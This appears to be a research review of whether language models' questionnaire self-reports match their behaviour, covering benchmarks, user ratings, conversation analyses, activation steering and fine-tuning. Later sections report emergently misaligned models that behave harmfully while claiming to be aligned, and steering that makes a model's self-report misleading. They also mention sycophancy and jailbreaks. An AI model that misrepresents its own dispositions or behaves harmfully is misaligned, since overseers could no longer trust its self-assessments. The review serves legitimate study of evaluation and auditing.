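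In the replies column, the average hides the fact that each pair of contrasting personas has one positive and one negative cosine, nearly equal in size in three of the four pairs. Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so figures of −0.59 and 0.62 suggest that the male and female personas shifted the model's values in much the same way. The presence of a persona apparently mattered more than whom it described. The use of fixed texts may partly explain this. An instruction to be 80 years old might change the advice a model writes, but here it could only change the probability of replies that someone else had already written in another voice.

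### From questionnaire statements to advice

In a situational judgment test, the model chooses an action in a described scenario, and the result does not rely on the probabilities of ready-made replies. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for police work. Experts wrote 20 scenarios, each with six possible actions, one for each HEXACO trait, and GPT-4.1 generated variations on the scenarios. Models, mainly Gemma 3 4B, then answered as fictional police officers. The officers' self-reported traits correlated at 0.25 to 0.35 with the traits expressed in their choices.

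Yost and colleagues regard this as evidence that the two kinds of test measure related things, whereas Song and colleagues interpret a similar figure as a substantial mismatch. The figures measure different things, since one compares personas and the other compares the ranking of values within a model. But in either case, a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation, so a self-report would predict individual choices poorly.

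The scenario test predicted results on other tests better than self-reports did. Agreeableness in the scenarios correlated at 0.70 with scores on EmoBench, the emotional intelligence test, compared with 0.51 for self-reported agreeableness. A few extreme personas may have contributed to both correlations. The disengaged "Avoider" officers, for example, scored far below the others on EmoBench and on several of the scenario traits. The situation explained 39 percent of the variation in choices, while the average effect of a persona explained 4 percent.

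*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (February 2026) links statements and scenarios more closely. Its test, STAR, starts with 260 questionnaire statements on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. The researchers reworded them as statements about giving advice. For example, "I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people who are upset with someone put themselves in that person's shoes. With this wording, a model does not have to rate feelings it may not have, and it is clear whose perspective to consider. Otherwise, if a user asked whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam, a model could show empathy for either the user or the friend.

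Only 155 statements could be turned into advice. For each one, Gemini 3 wrote 16 requests from a user torn between two actions, one that follows the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every request, and 2,262 requests remained. To test the checkers, the researchers paired 100 requests with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8 to 87 percent. Ten other people then chose the better action for each request.

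The researchers gave each request 20 times to each of 25 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The models answered in free text, and an LLM judge identified which action each answer recommended. Identifying the recommended action is much simpler than rating empathy, and the judge's decisions matched the researchers' own in all 100 cases they checked.

### Why STAR uses scenarios that divide people

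Each model also rated the reworded statements from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with the advice only in scenarios where fewer than 70 percent of people agreed on the better action.

Some situations have an obvious answer. In one scenario, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user has not checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone who judged it preferred to wait. A model that gives the same advice may be cautious by disposition or may just recognise a bad idea. Conversely, a model that generally favours seeing the other person's point of view can consistently advise against it when that view is harmful. When people split six to four, a model's own leaning should have more influence on its advice.

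Even in these scenarios, self-reports predicted the models' advice poorly. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. The relationship was even weaker when the researchers included every scenario. They present these results in graphs without a correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is hard to judge or compare with other studies.

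The impulsiveness result is less contradictory than it sounds. The comparison treats a rating of 4 and a 50 percent recommendation rate as the same neutral point, but the recommendation rate depends on how tempting the scenario writer made each option. A model could, without contradiction, favor thinking before acting in most situations and recommend the quicker option in most of these dilemmas. The researchers also did not ask people to rate the statements, so there are no human self-reports to compare with the models'. The ranking of the models is better evidence because every model was given the same scenarios.

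Random variation in the advice is unlikely to be the cause. Even when people were evenly divided, a model on average gave the same recommendation in more than 90 percent of its 20 replies. Ten models from different series also agreed with one another at least 83 percent of the time.

This consistency comes from a prompt that told models to reply in no more than two sentences and to recommend exactly one action. Without it, most models replied that both options were possible. As with forced choices about values, the scores show which way a model leans when it must take a side. The prompt is especially problematic for measuring impulsiveness because it rules out cautious answers, such as advising the user to take more time. A model that described itself as careful and would normally list the risks on both sides could appear impulsive only because of the prompt. The researchers consider the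 prompt realistic, since users sometimes insist on a clear answer, and it does show what those users would get. Scoring unrestricted replies as well would show how much of the mismatch depends on the prompt.

### A questionnaire about models' own habits

Questionnaires written for people might fail because models do not differ from one another in the ways that people do. Contreras (June 2026) therefore wrote 300 items about habits that research has found in language models, such as adding disclaimers, refusing harmless requests or agreeing too readily with users. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and the other 60 were scenarios with four options. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

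Factor analysis sorted 100 of the 240 statements into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha is between 0.93 and 0.97, and the groups were nearly the same in the first 15 runs as in the last 15. The groups are also distinct from the Big Five.

To measure behaviour, the models replied five times to each of 20 casual requests, such as how many litter boxes two cats need or whether to drop out of college one semester before the end. This produced 2,500 replies. A total of 151 people rated 300 of them. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as LLM judges for the full set, except that none of them rated models from its own developer. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models:

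| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

Self-reports correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09 on average. Raters often disagreed about individual replies, but each model's score is more reliable because it averages about 37 ratings. The last column gives the reliability of these averages. For guardedness, a perfect self-report would still have correlated with people's ratings at about 0.78, so noise in the ratings cannot explain the observed correlation of −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people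 rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity is the exception, with an observed correlation of 0.40. Because its reliability is only 0.31, the highest correlation to expect is about 0.56, and the observed value is 71 percent of that. The relation is plausible because unrequested extras in a reply are easy to see and neither answer is especially flattering. However, self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a model's replies (0.12). It correlated more strongly with how often the model offered further help (0.35).

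With 25 models, the 95 percent interval for the verbosity correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so the true relation could be strong or absent. Leaving out one developer at a time gave estimates from 0.20 to 0.47. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. It may take more, because models from the same developer share training methods and are not fully independent.

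### Agreement with opposite statements, again

A less favorable explanation for the high alphas is the way the statements are scored. Contreras worded about half of them in reverse, but the factor analysis grouped them so that all the statements in a group are scored in the same direction. In the scoring key, disagreeing with any of the 55 statements for responsiveness and deference raises a model's score on that trait, as does agreeing with any of the 45 for guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

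A model that answered 5 to everything would therefore get the lowest possible score for responsiveness and deference and the highest for the other three. Meyer and colleagues show that scales without effective reversed items can reach an alpha above 0.9 from response bias alone. The contents of the groups are also a concern, because a model's responsiveness score rises both when it disagrees that it treats a user's instructions as a starting point and when it disagrees that it follows them exactly.

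The correlations between the factors also fit this explanation. Across the 25 models, responsiveness and boldness correlated at −0.63, and deference and guardedness at −0.64. In each pair, agreement raises one score and lowers the other. Responsiveness and deference, which both reward disagreement, correlated at 0.43. Real differences in habits could produce the same signs, but Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may have inflated the alphas. If much of what separates the models on these scales is their readiness to agree, one would expect the scores to predict behaviour poorly.

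This weakens the argument that, because the items describe models' own habits, the mismatch must come from self-report itself. Measuring new constructs does not help if the same response bias still dominates the answers. The study shows that a questionnaire can pass the standard reliability checks and still fail to predict behaviour, but not that a balanced questionnaire about the same habits would fail.

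### When LLM judges agree with the self-report

For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Contreras suggests that the self-reports and the judges' ratings may both reflect a standard, learned in training, of what a helpful assistant sounds like. If so, a developer who checked a helpfulness questionnaire only against LLM judges would consider it valid, even though its scores would not match the ratings of people who read the replies. Using several judges would not reveal the problem if they all had the same bias.

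Longer or more heavily formatted replies do not explain the result. After controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation was 0.67 with the judges' ratings and 0.30 with people's. The judges' verbosity ratings were biased towards length, correlating at 0.87 with the word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. But self-reported verbosity was almost unrelated to the word count, so the self-reports do not have that bias.

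The evidence for a shared bias in responsiveness is suggestive at best. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042 and would not be significant after correcting for the five factors tested. Contreras also tested whether a single common factor could explain all three sets of scores. If it could, self-reports and people's ratings should correlate at 0.31 or higher, the product of the other two correlations (0.53 × 0.59). The observed 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the gap could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the analysis had ruled out a single factor, but that result did not hold after correcting a scoring error that had mixed statements running in opposite directions.

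Part of the difference comes from noise, since the judges' scores average all 2,500 replies and people's cover only 300. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation with people's scores from 0.18 to 0.26, which only partly closes the gap. The models' general ability may also contribute. A high responsiveness score requires disagreeing with many statements, and Meyer and colleagues found less response bias in proprietary models than in open ones. If more capable models are less prone to agree and also write replies that judges prefer, the two scores would correlate without any shared standard. Having people rate many more replies and controlling for each model's results on general benchmarks would help separate these explanations.

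## What users and conversation records show

In most of these tests, researchers chose the requests and scored the replies. Users can also judge a chatbot's character, and records of real conversations show how a model responds to requests researchers didn't plan.

### Five hundred chatbots and their users

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, tested whether a chatbot's questionnaire scores match the impression it makes on its users. They built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o. Each prompt set one Big Five trait high or low with five adjectives, such as "extremely kind" and "extremely honest" for high agreeableness, and left the other four traits open. They used ten sets of adjectives for each end of each trait and combined each set with five tasks: a job interview, help with problems in a public service job, emotional support, travel planning and a guided lesson.

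Each chatbot answered three Big Five questionnaires, with its personality description in the prompt. Then 500 people recruited online each did a task with one chatbot, usually over eight or nine turns. They rated its personality on a 15-item version of the BFI-2 and filled in a second questionnaire about the experience. These are the average scores over the five tasks for chatbots set low and high on each trait, with the correlation across all 500 chatbots:

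| Trait | Self-report, low and high | Users' ratings, low and high | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.22 / 4.86 | 3.27 / 4.00 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 1.50 / 4.87 | 1.69 / 4.11 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.14 / 4.82 | 3.54 / 4.15 | 0.25 |
| Neuroticism | 1.06 / 4.87 | 1.79 / 2.76 | 0.33 |
| Openness | 1.33 / 4.88 | 3.27 / 3.75 | 0.23 |

The prompts moved the chatbots' self-reports across almost the whole scale, but users' ratings changed nearly as much only for agreeableness. In the emotional support task, chatbots prompted to be low and high in conscientiousness rated themselves 1.10 and 4.47, while users rated them 3.97 and 3.93. A designer who relied on the questionnaire would think the prompts had worked, although users saw no difference. As with the persona prompts in Li and colleagues' benchmark, the self-reports may mostly echo the wording of the prompt.

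Zou and colleagues describe the correlations as weak, but their average of 0.32 is close to the 0.36 that research they cite found between people's self-ratings and ratings by others. Chatbots with such extreme settings should be easier to read than people. But for any given trait, four fifths of the chatbots had no instruction, and only one person rated each chatbot, so nobody knows how closely two users would have agreed. The small differences between the low and high settings are therefore stronger evidence of a gap than the correlations are.

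Chatbots' self-reports also hardly predicted how much users liked the interaction. The highest correlation was 0.19, for agreeableness in emotional support. Users' ratings of the chatbot's personality correlated much more strongly with their liking, at up to 0.76 for conscientiousness in travel planning. But the same person supplied both scores, and someone who enjoyed the chat may rate everything about the chatbot favourably.

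The travel planning results suggest that this happened. The chatbots' self-reported agreeableness correlated at 0.60 with how agreeable users perceived them to be, which correlated at 0.71 with the quality of the users' experience. If more agreeable chatbots gave people a better experience because they seemed more agreeable, self-reports should have correlated with experience at about 0.60 × 0.71 = 0.43, but the actual correlation was 0.08.

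Ratings based on conversations may still be a better guide than self-reports. Zou and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the transcripts and users' ratings, and the personality scores it gave then matched users' impressions better on average than the self-reports did. *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) had LLM agents play a friend, relative or coworker of the model being assessed, talk with it and rate it. Their ratings were also closer to human judgments than the model's self-ratings, and combining ratings from more observers helped, up to about five to seven observers.

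### How Anthropic extracted values from private conversations

Users in that experiment were given a task, but in *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied what people chose to ask Claude. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91 percent of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller Claude model removed conversations that mainly called for facts, such as whether a database query was correct. This left 308,210 conversations (44 percent) that required some judgment.

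Huang and colleagues define a value as a normative consideration that guides how a model chooses a response. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and label the values in the assistant's replies in one to four words. For example, if a user complained that their job did not suit them and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". For users, it recorded only values they had stated outright. It also classified whether the assistant supported, resisted or reframed the user's values.

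No person read the conversations. The researchers told the model to leave out private details, discarded any label that came from only one or a few conversations, and checked the remaining labels again for private information. As a result, they had only totals to analyse and could normally compare just two features at a time, such as task and value. To find out how often Claude repeated users' values when it supported or resisted them, they had to draw a second sample of 1.5 million conversations.

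The model identified 3,307 different values in Claude's replies, with about four per conversation. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 percent of conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). Practical values and epistemic values (those concerning knowledge and reasoning) together made up 54 percent of all the values recorded. Values surveys designed for people barely cover qualities like clarity and thoroughness, so they may miss many of the differences between assistants.

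### How the values changed with the task and the user

To find values that were typical of a context, Huang and colleagues compared the number of times a value and a context occurred together with the number expected if they were unrelated:

residual = (observed − expected) / √(expected × (1 − share of the value) × (1 − share of the context))

Suppose a task and a value each occur in 1 percent of 300,000 conversations. By chance they should coincide in 30. If they coincide in 60, the residual is 5.5, above the threshold of 4.33 that the researchers set to allow for thousands of comparisons. Some of the associations they found were:

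| Context | Values that Claude expressed more than expected |
|---|---|
| Relationship advice | Healthy boundaries, mutual respect |
| Controversial historical events | Historical accuracy |
| Ethics of technology | Human agency |
| Marketing for beauty products | Expertise, safety first, ethical marketing |
| User values competence | Accountability, humility |
| User values deception | Ethical integrity, harm prevention, honesty |

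These associations are plausible, but the residuals can't rank them by strength. In a sample of 30,000 conversations, the same doubling would give a residual of only 1.7, so a large residual may just mean that the value and the task are both common. Huang and colleagues use residuals of 24.55 and 20.73 to argue that historical accuracy is more closely tied to discussions of controversial events than creative collaboration is to writing science fiction, but the figures don't establish that.

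Claude supported the user's values in about 43 percent of conversations, reframed them in 6.6 percent and resisted them in 5.4 percent. In most of the others, the user expressed no values. When the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1 percent of cases where it was supportive and 1.2 percent where it strongly resisted. For professionalism, the match rate was 69.1 percent, three times the share of all conversations in which Claude expressed that value.

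It is unclear what this mirroring means, because some matches show only that the assistant followed instructions, as when a user asks for a professional cover letter and receives one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether mirroring is appropriate or a form of sycophancy. *Chameleon LLMs* (Xing, Niu and Srivastava, 2025) also reports that chatbots adapt their conversational style to the user's persona. A model's average profile in real use therefore partly reflects its users.

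Claude was most likely to state its values openly when it disagreed. It did so in 91.4 percent of conversations where it strongly resisted the user, compared with 36.9 percent of those where the user expressed no values. The stated values were more often ethical or epistemic, such as intellectual honesty. The values a model states, even in ordinary conversation, are therefore a selective sample of those its replies express.

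### Later studies and public conversations

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations, divided equally between three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. A Claude model marked each value on a fixed list of 339 as present or absent. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's values, then looked for values that tended to occur together. They summarised the results on four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution (getting the job done in a polished, confident way).

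Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations, and Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic points out that two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different ideas of how good it is.

The differences between models are small for any single conversation. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a gap of 0.38 standard deviations means a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 percent of the time (50 percent would mean no difference). According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes together explain about 15 percent of the variation that remained after the adjustments.

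Anthropic sees it as a good sign that the profiles match the impressions of its staff and users, who describe Sonnet 4.6 as warm and Opus 4.7 as prone to hedging. This match is some evidence of validity, but The Decoder notes that it is not an independent check and that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models studied, assigned the labels. The researchers tested the labels on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out remaining language bias.

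Outside researchers can't rerun these analyses on the private conversations, but they can use public collections. The best known is WildChat, which *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes as a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, shared with the users' consent. That study examines how people phrase their requests, not the model's character. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) uses a model to check conversations between people and language models for 15 preset values, with a prompt similar to Huang and colleagues'. A fixed list makes models easier to compare but can't detect values that aren't on it.

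WildChat also gives an idea of how often values conflict in ordinary requests. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* used GPT-4o mini to classify 10,000 opening messages in English. Only 92 asked for advice, and 23 of those involved a clear conflict between values. The count leaves out conflicts that arose later in a conversation or in other kinds of request, so the true figure must be higher. Still, tests built from dilemmas seem to measure behaviour in a small part of ordinary use.

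### What conversation records add and lack

Real conversations contain requests that researchers would not think to write. Huang and colleagues found values such as "dominance" and "amorality" in Claude's replies, most of them in about 0.01 percent of conversations, or around 30 in their sample. A test with 1,000 equally varied prompts would probably have found none. The researchers passed these cases to Anthropic's safety teams because they looked like jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

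However, users choose which model to use and what to ask it. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users in 9.5 percent of conversations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 3.0 percent, but people used Opus more for academic papers and fiction. The order was reversed in two tasks when Opus was compared with the main sample, which was mostly 3.5 Sonnet. Opus strongly resisted in 7.9 percent of creative writing conversations, compared with 9.4 percent in the main sample, and in 0.0 percent of software development conversations, compared with 0.7 percent. The overall difference may therefore come largely from what people asked. Opus did remain more supportive in creative writing, with strong support in 58.7 percent of conversations, compared with 40.2 percent in the main sample. The 2026 study adjusts for tasks and user values, but a Claude model also labelled those.

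Conversation records also lack correct answers and known outcomes. If Claude tells someone to set boundaries with a sister, researchers can't tell from the record whether the advice was good, what the sister believed or how the user felt afterwards. This makes the records much better suited to studying values than theory of mind, emotional intelligence or self-efficacy, which can't be assessed without a correct answer or a known outcome.

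Researchers also disagree about what counts as expressing a value. In one WildChat example, ChatGPT shortened a product title for an artificial dessert at a user's request. The extraction prompt returned "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence", while a stricter prompt limited to stated values returned none. If Claude writes a prayer on request, the label may be "religious devotion", although the devotion is the user's. The share of conversations in which users were found to express values also depended on the prompt. It was 45 percent when Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed explicit values and 64 percent when it judged how the assistant had responded to the users' values.

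Human reviewers judged the labels for Claude's values reasonable in 98.8 percent of 80 conversations. But they could already see the labels, and agreeing with a label is easier than choosing the same one independently. The researchers also did not measure agreement between reviewers. The labels are therefore defensible, but another team might not find the same values.

No published study appears to have compared a model's questionnaire scores with its own logged conversations. Song and colleagues list seven earlier comparisons of self-reports with behaviour, and none used such logs. Zou and colleagues came closest, but their users talked with assigned characters and did assigned tasks.

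Anthropic already has the conversation data for a direct test. Its 2026 sample contains about 5,000 conversations for each of 60 combinations of model and language. Researchers could ask the same three models, in the same 20 languages, how cautious or warm they are, and see whether the answers predict the models' positions on the matching axes. They would have to give the questionnaires in separate conversations, which Kocielnik and colleagues consider the relevant test for deployment because users rarely see a model's self-report before asking for help. The 60 results would not be fully independent, and translation could change the meaning of the questions, so the researchers would also need to compare the three models within each language.

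## Experiments that alter the model itself

Researchers change a model through further training or activation steering to see whether its self-report and behaviour change together. This is a stronger test of whether one disposition produces both than comparing the model's questionnaire scores with its conversations, since the two could match closely without a shared disposition.

### Activation steering step by step

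As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. To steer a model towards risk-taking, a researcher first gives it texts about bold people and texts about cautious people, and records the activations for each. Subtracting the cautious average from the bold average gives a direction. The researcher then adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model does something else, such as answering a questionnaire:

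new activations = old activations + dose × σ × direction

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's usual activations along the direction. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for the bold texts and (1, 2) for the cautious ones. The difference is (4, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. If σ is 0.5, a dose of 1 adds 0.5 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged.

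The intervention leaves the prompt and the model's weights unchanged. A researcher can therefore apply the same intervention during a questionnaire and a behavioural task, using separate conversations so that neither primes the other.

### Nine directions for risk-taking

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of finding a direction for risk-taking in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families.

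The Columbia Card Task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task measured behaviour. In the balloon task, each pump earns money, but the money is lost if the balloon bursts, which happens at an unknown point. The model states in advance how many pumps it would make.

For self-report, the researchers used the Big Five Inventory and DOSPERT, which asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky things. They scored the Big Five answers on how closely these matched the profile of risk-takers, who tend to be high in openness and extraversion and low in the other three traits.

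Pushing activations in any direction can disturb a model's answers, so the researchers also steered each model with eight random directions at the same layers and dose. For each direction, they measured the difference between a positive and a negative push. An effect counted only if this difference was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average of the random directions' differences, in the intended direction. This is much stricter than testing against zero, which could have made a shift of less than one card look significant.

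| Source of the direction | Methods | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles that never mention risk | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The five methods based on trait descriptions changed self-report in 31 of 40 cases and behaviour in none of 40. A case is one method applied to one model on one questionnaire or task. Directions derived from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 cases but mostly left self-report within the random range. Raising the dose to up to eight times the standard level did not eliminate this difference between self-report and behaviour.

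The description-based directions had much weaker effects than the descriptions themselves had as prompts, so a direction evidently misses much of what its description does. Even at the highest dose, the thrill-seeking direction had about a fifth of its description's effect on self-report and less than a tenth of its effect on behaviour.

### What the directions may represent

The instruction-based directions seem to link self-report and behaviour, but one of the instructions was "Flip as many cards as possible", which could make the model favour large numbers in general. To check this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for surface features such as quantities and task wording, and removed from the steering directions anything they shared with these. The instruction-based directions kept 32 percent of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74 percent for directions derived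 from the model's own choices. However, taking more risk in the card game means choosing a larger number, so the correction may also have removed part of the risk-taking that the directions were meant to represent.

It is less clear that the choice-based directions represent risk-taking. To find them, the researchers varied a game's payoffs and number of loss cards, then compared the versions in which each model would turn many cards with those in which it would turn few. A model presumably turns more cards when the game is more favourable. The directions may therefore make a game look safer or more rewarding, which could lead the model to turn more cards without giving it any reason to describe itself as bold. Directions from one game also kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to take risks.

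### Making self-report and behaviour agree or conflict

The directions that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-report, so removing any overlap between them had little effect. This let Kocielnik and colleagues combine one of each:

combined direction = (1 − β) × behaviour direction ± β × self-report direction

They varied β from 0.3 to 0.7 and rescaled the result to the usual length. With the plus sign, self-report and behaviour moved the same way in 91 percent of cases. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite ways in 77 percent of cases (69 to 89 percent, depending on the model), so some models described themselves as more cautious while taking more risks.

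These percentages count the direction of each change, not its size. The researchers also produced the agreement by pushing both outputs at once, so it isn't the kind of agreement an auditor would hope to find. The conflict is more informative because it means anyone with access to a model's weights could make a self-report misleading without retraining the model.

These results cover one trait in four fairly small models, which made single decisions rather than working through a long task. The balloon results are the least certain because the models assigned only about 4 percent of their probability to valid answers. Risk-taking is also difficult to measure consistently across methods. Kocielnik and colleagues note that, in people, risk questionnaires agree with one another, but behavioural risk tasks correlate only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other.

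### Training a model on its choices

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, found much closer agreement. They trained models to behave in a particular way, but not to describe that behaviour, and then asked the models about themselves. Models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments. In one, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50 percent chance of a large reward, to smaller certain gains. It then answered questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and rated its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. All of its answers matched its training. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to write insecure code described its code accurately in 82 to 85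 percent of answers. The rate of accurate answers was lower, at 56 to 72 percent, for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to get users to say a secret word.

This training seems to work much like steering. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on risky or safe choices. They found that the training added nearly the same direction to the model's activations each time, even when the input was an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. When they left the weights unchanged and trained only a single steering direction on the choices, the model also reported the matching preference.

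The model may not need much self-knowledge to do this. The words most strongly linked to the direction for safe choices included "cautious" and "lowering". A direction that makes such words more likely could also produce the right one-word answer to a question about risk or safety. The ability is also limited. When Wang and colleagues trained the model to take risks only if a trigger appeared in the prompt, it learned the behaviour almost perfectly but was worse than the untrained model at reporting that it had a trigger.

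*Looking Inward* (2024) reports some evidence for a deeper kind of self-knowledge. Models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, and their predictions changed when their behaviour did. Unlike the models in Betley and colleagues' experiments, however, these models had been trained to predict themselves.

### Harmful training and self-assessment

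Training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it harmful in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) used this effect to test whether a model's self-ratings shift when its behaviour changes and shift back when that change is reversed. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code.

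The models answered 320 provocative prompts ten times each, and the most harmful reply to each prompt counted. They also rated themselves on qualities such as honesty and harmlessness. Averaged over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is worse, the scores were:

| Training | Harmful behaviour | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
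| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, harmful behaviour and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79. Much of this correlation arose because harmful training shifted both scores a lot. The exception that would matter most to a developer is the retrained trivia models, which rated themselves as nearly back to normal but still behaved much worse than before. This gap came mainly from the two smaller models, while the largest model's harmfulness fell to 0.18.

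Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that agreement also depends on the subject of the harmful training. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of six datasets and asked each resulting model whether it was more like a described aligned AI or a misaligned one.

| Training data | Prompts with a harmful reply in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
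|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |

The last three models' self-ratings reflected some of the change. On the graded scales that Vaugrante and colleagues had used, they rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. In a forced choice, however, they unanimously claimed to be aligned, so an auditor who used only that question would have missed the warning in the scale ratings.

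In a preliminary analysis of the activations, Weckauff and colleagues also found that the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction for self-assessment in every model, including the three that described themselves accurately. Self-report and behaviour can therefore agree closely even when their directions are nearly perpendicular, as Kocielnik and colleagues found for risk. Training can move a model along both directions at once.

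### Training on questionnaire answers

The reverse experiment is to train a model's self-report and look for a change in behaviour. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to give the lowest rating to statements expressing one of Schwartz's ten values, and to rate statements expressing the other nine as before. Ratings of new statements about the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on a six-point scale.

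The models then judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the person who refused. The researchers measured the shift towards the expected verdict on a scale where 0 means no change and 200 a complete reversal. The shift averaged 5.1 for Falcon3 7B, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 for Qwen3 8B. Steering with directions built from the same value statements produced averages between −0.8 and 1.2.

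Training on self-report can therefore affect more than self-report, even in small models, although judging a stranger's conduct is still quite different from acting. The effect also depended on wording. None of the models shifted as expected when trained to rate conformity low, perhaps because most of the conformity statements were about obeying rules and showing restraint. When Nie and colleagues rewrote these statements to describe active behaviour, all three models shifted slightly in the expected direction. Making statements about three other values less active weakened their effect.

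### Persona vectors and warmth

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are steering directions for character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The model generates responses with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. Developers can add the vector to strengthen the trait, subtract it to suppress the trait, or track the model's activations along it to detect a change in character.

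Kocielnik and colleagues tested nine methods, including a persona vector for being "risk-seeking and bold", which did not measurably change behaviour in either game. This may not contradict the earlier work because, as they point out, research on personality in models has almost always measured only questionnaire answers or generated text. A vector could make a model write like a bold person without making it turn over more cards.

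Training a model for one trait can have much wider effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on factual and medical questions.

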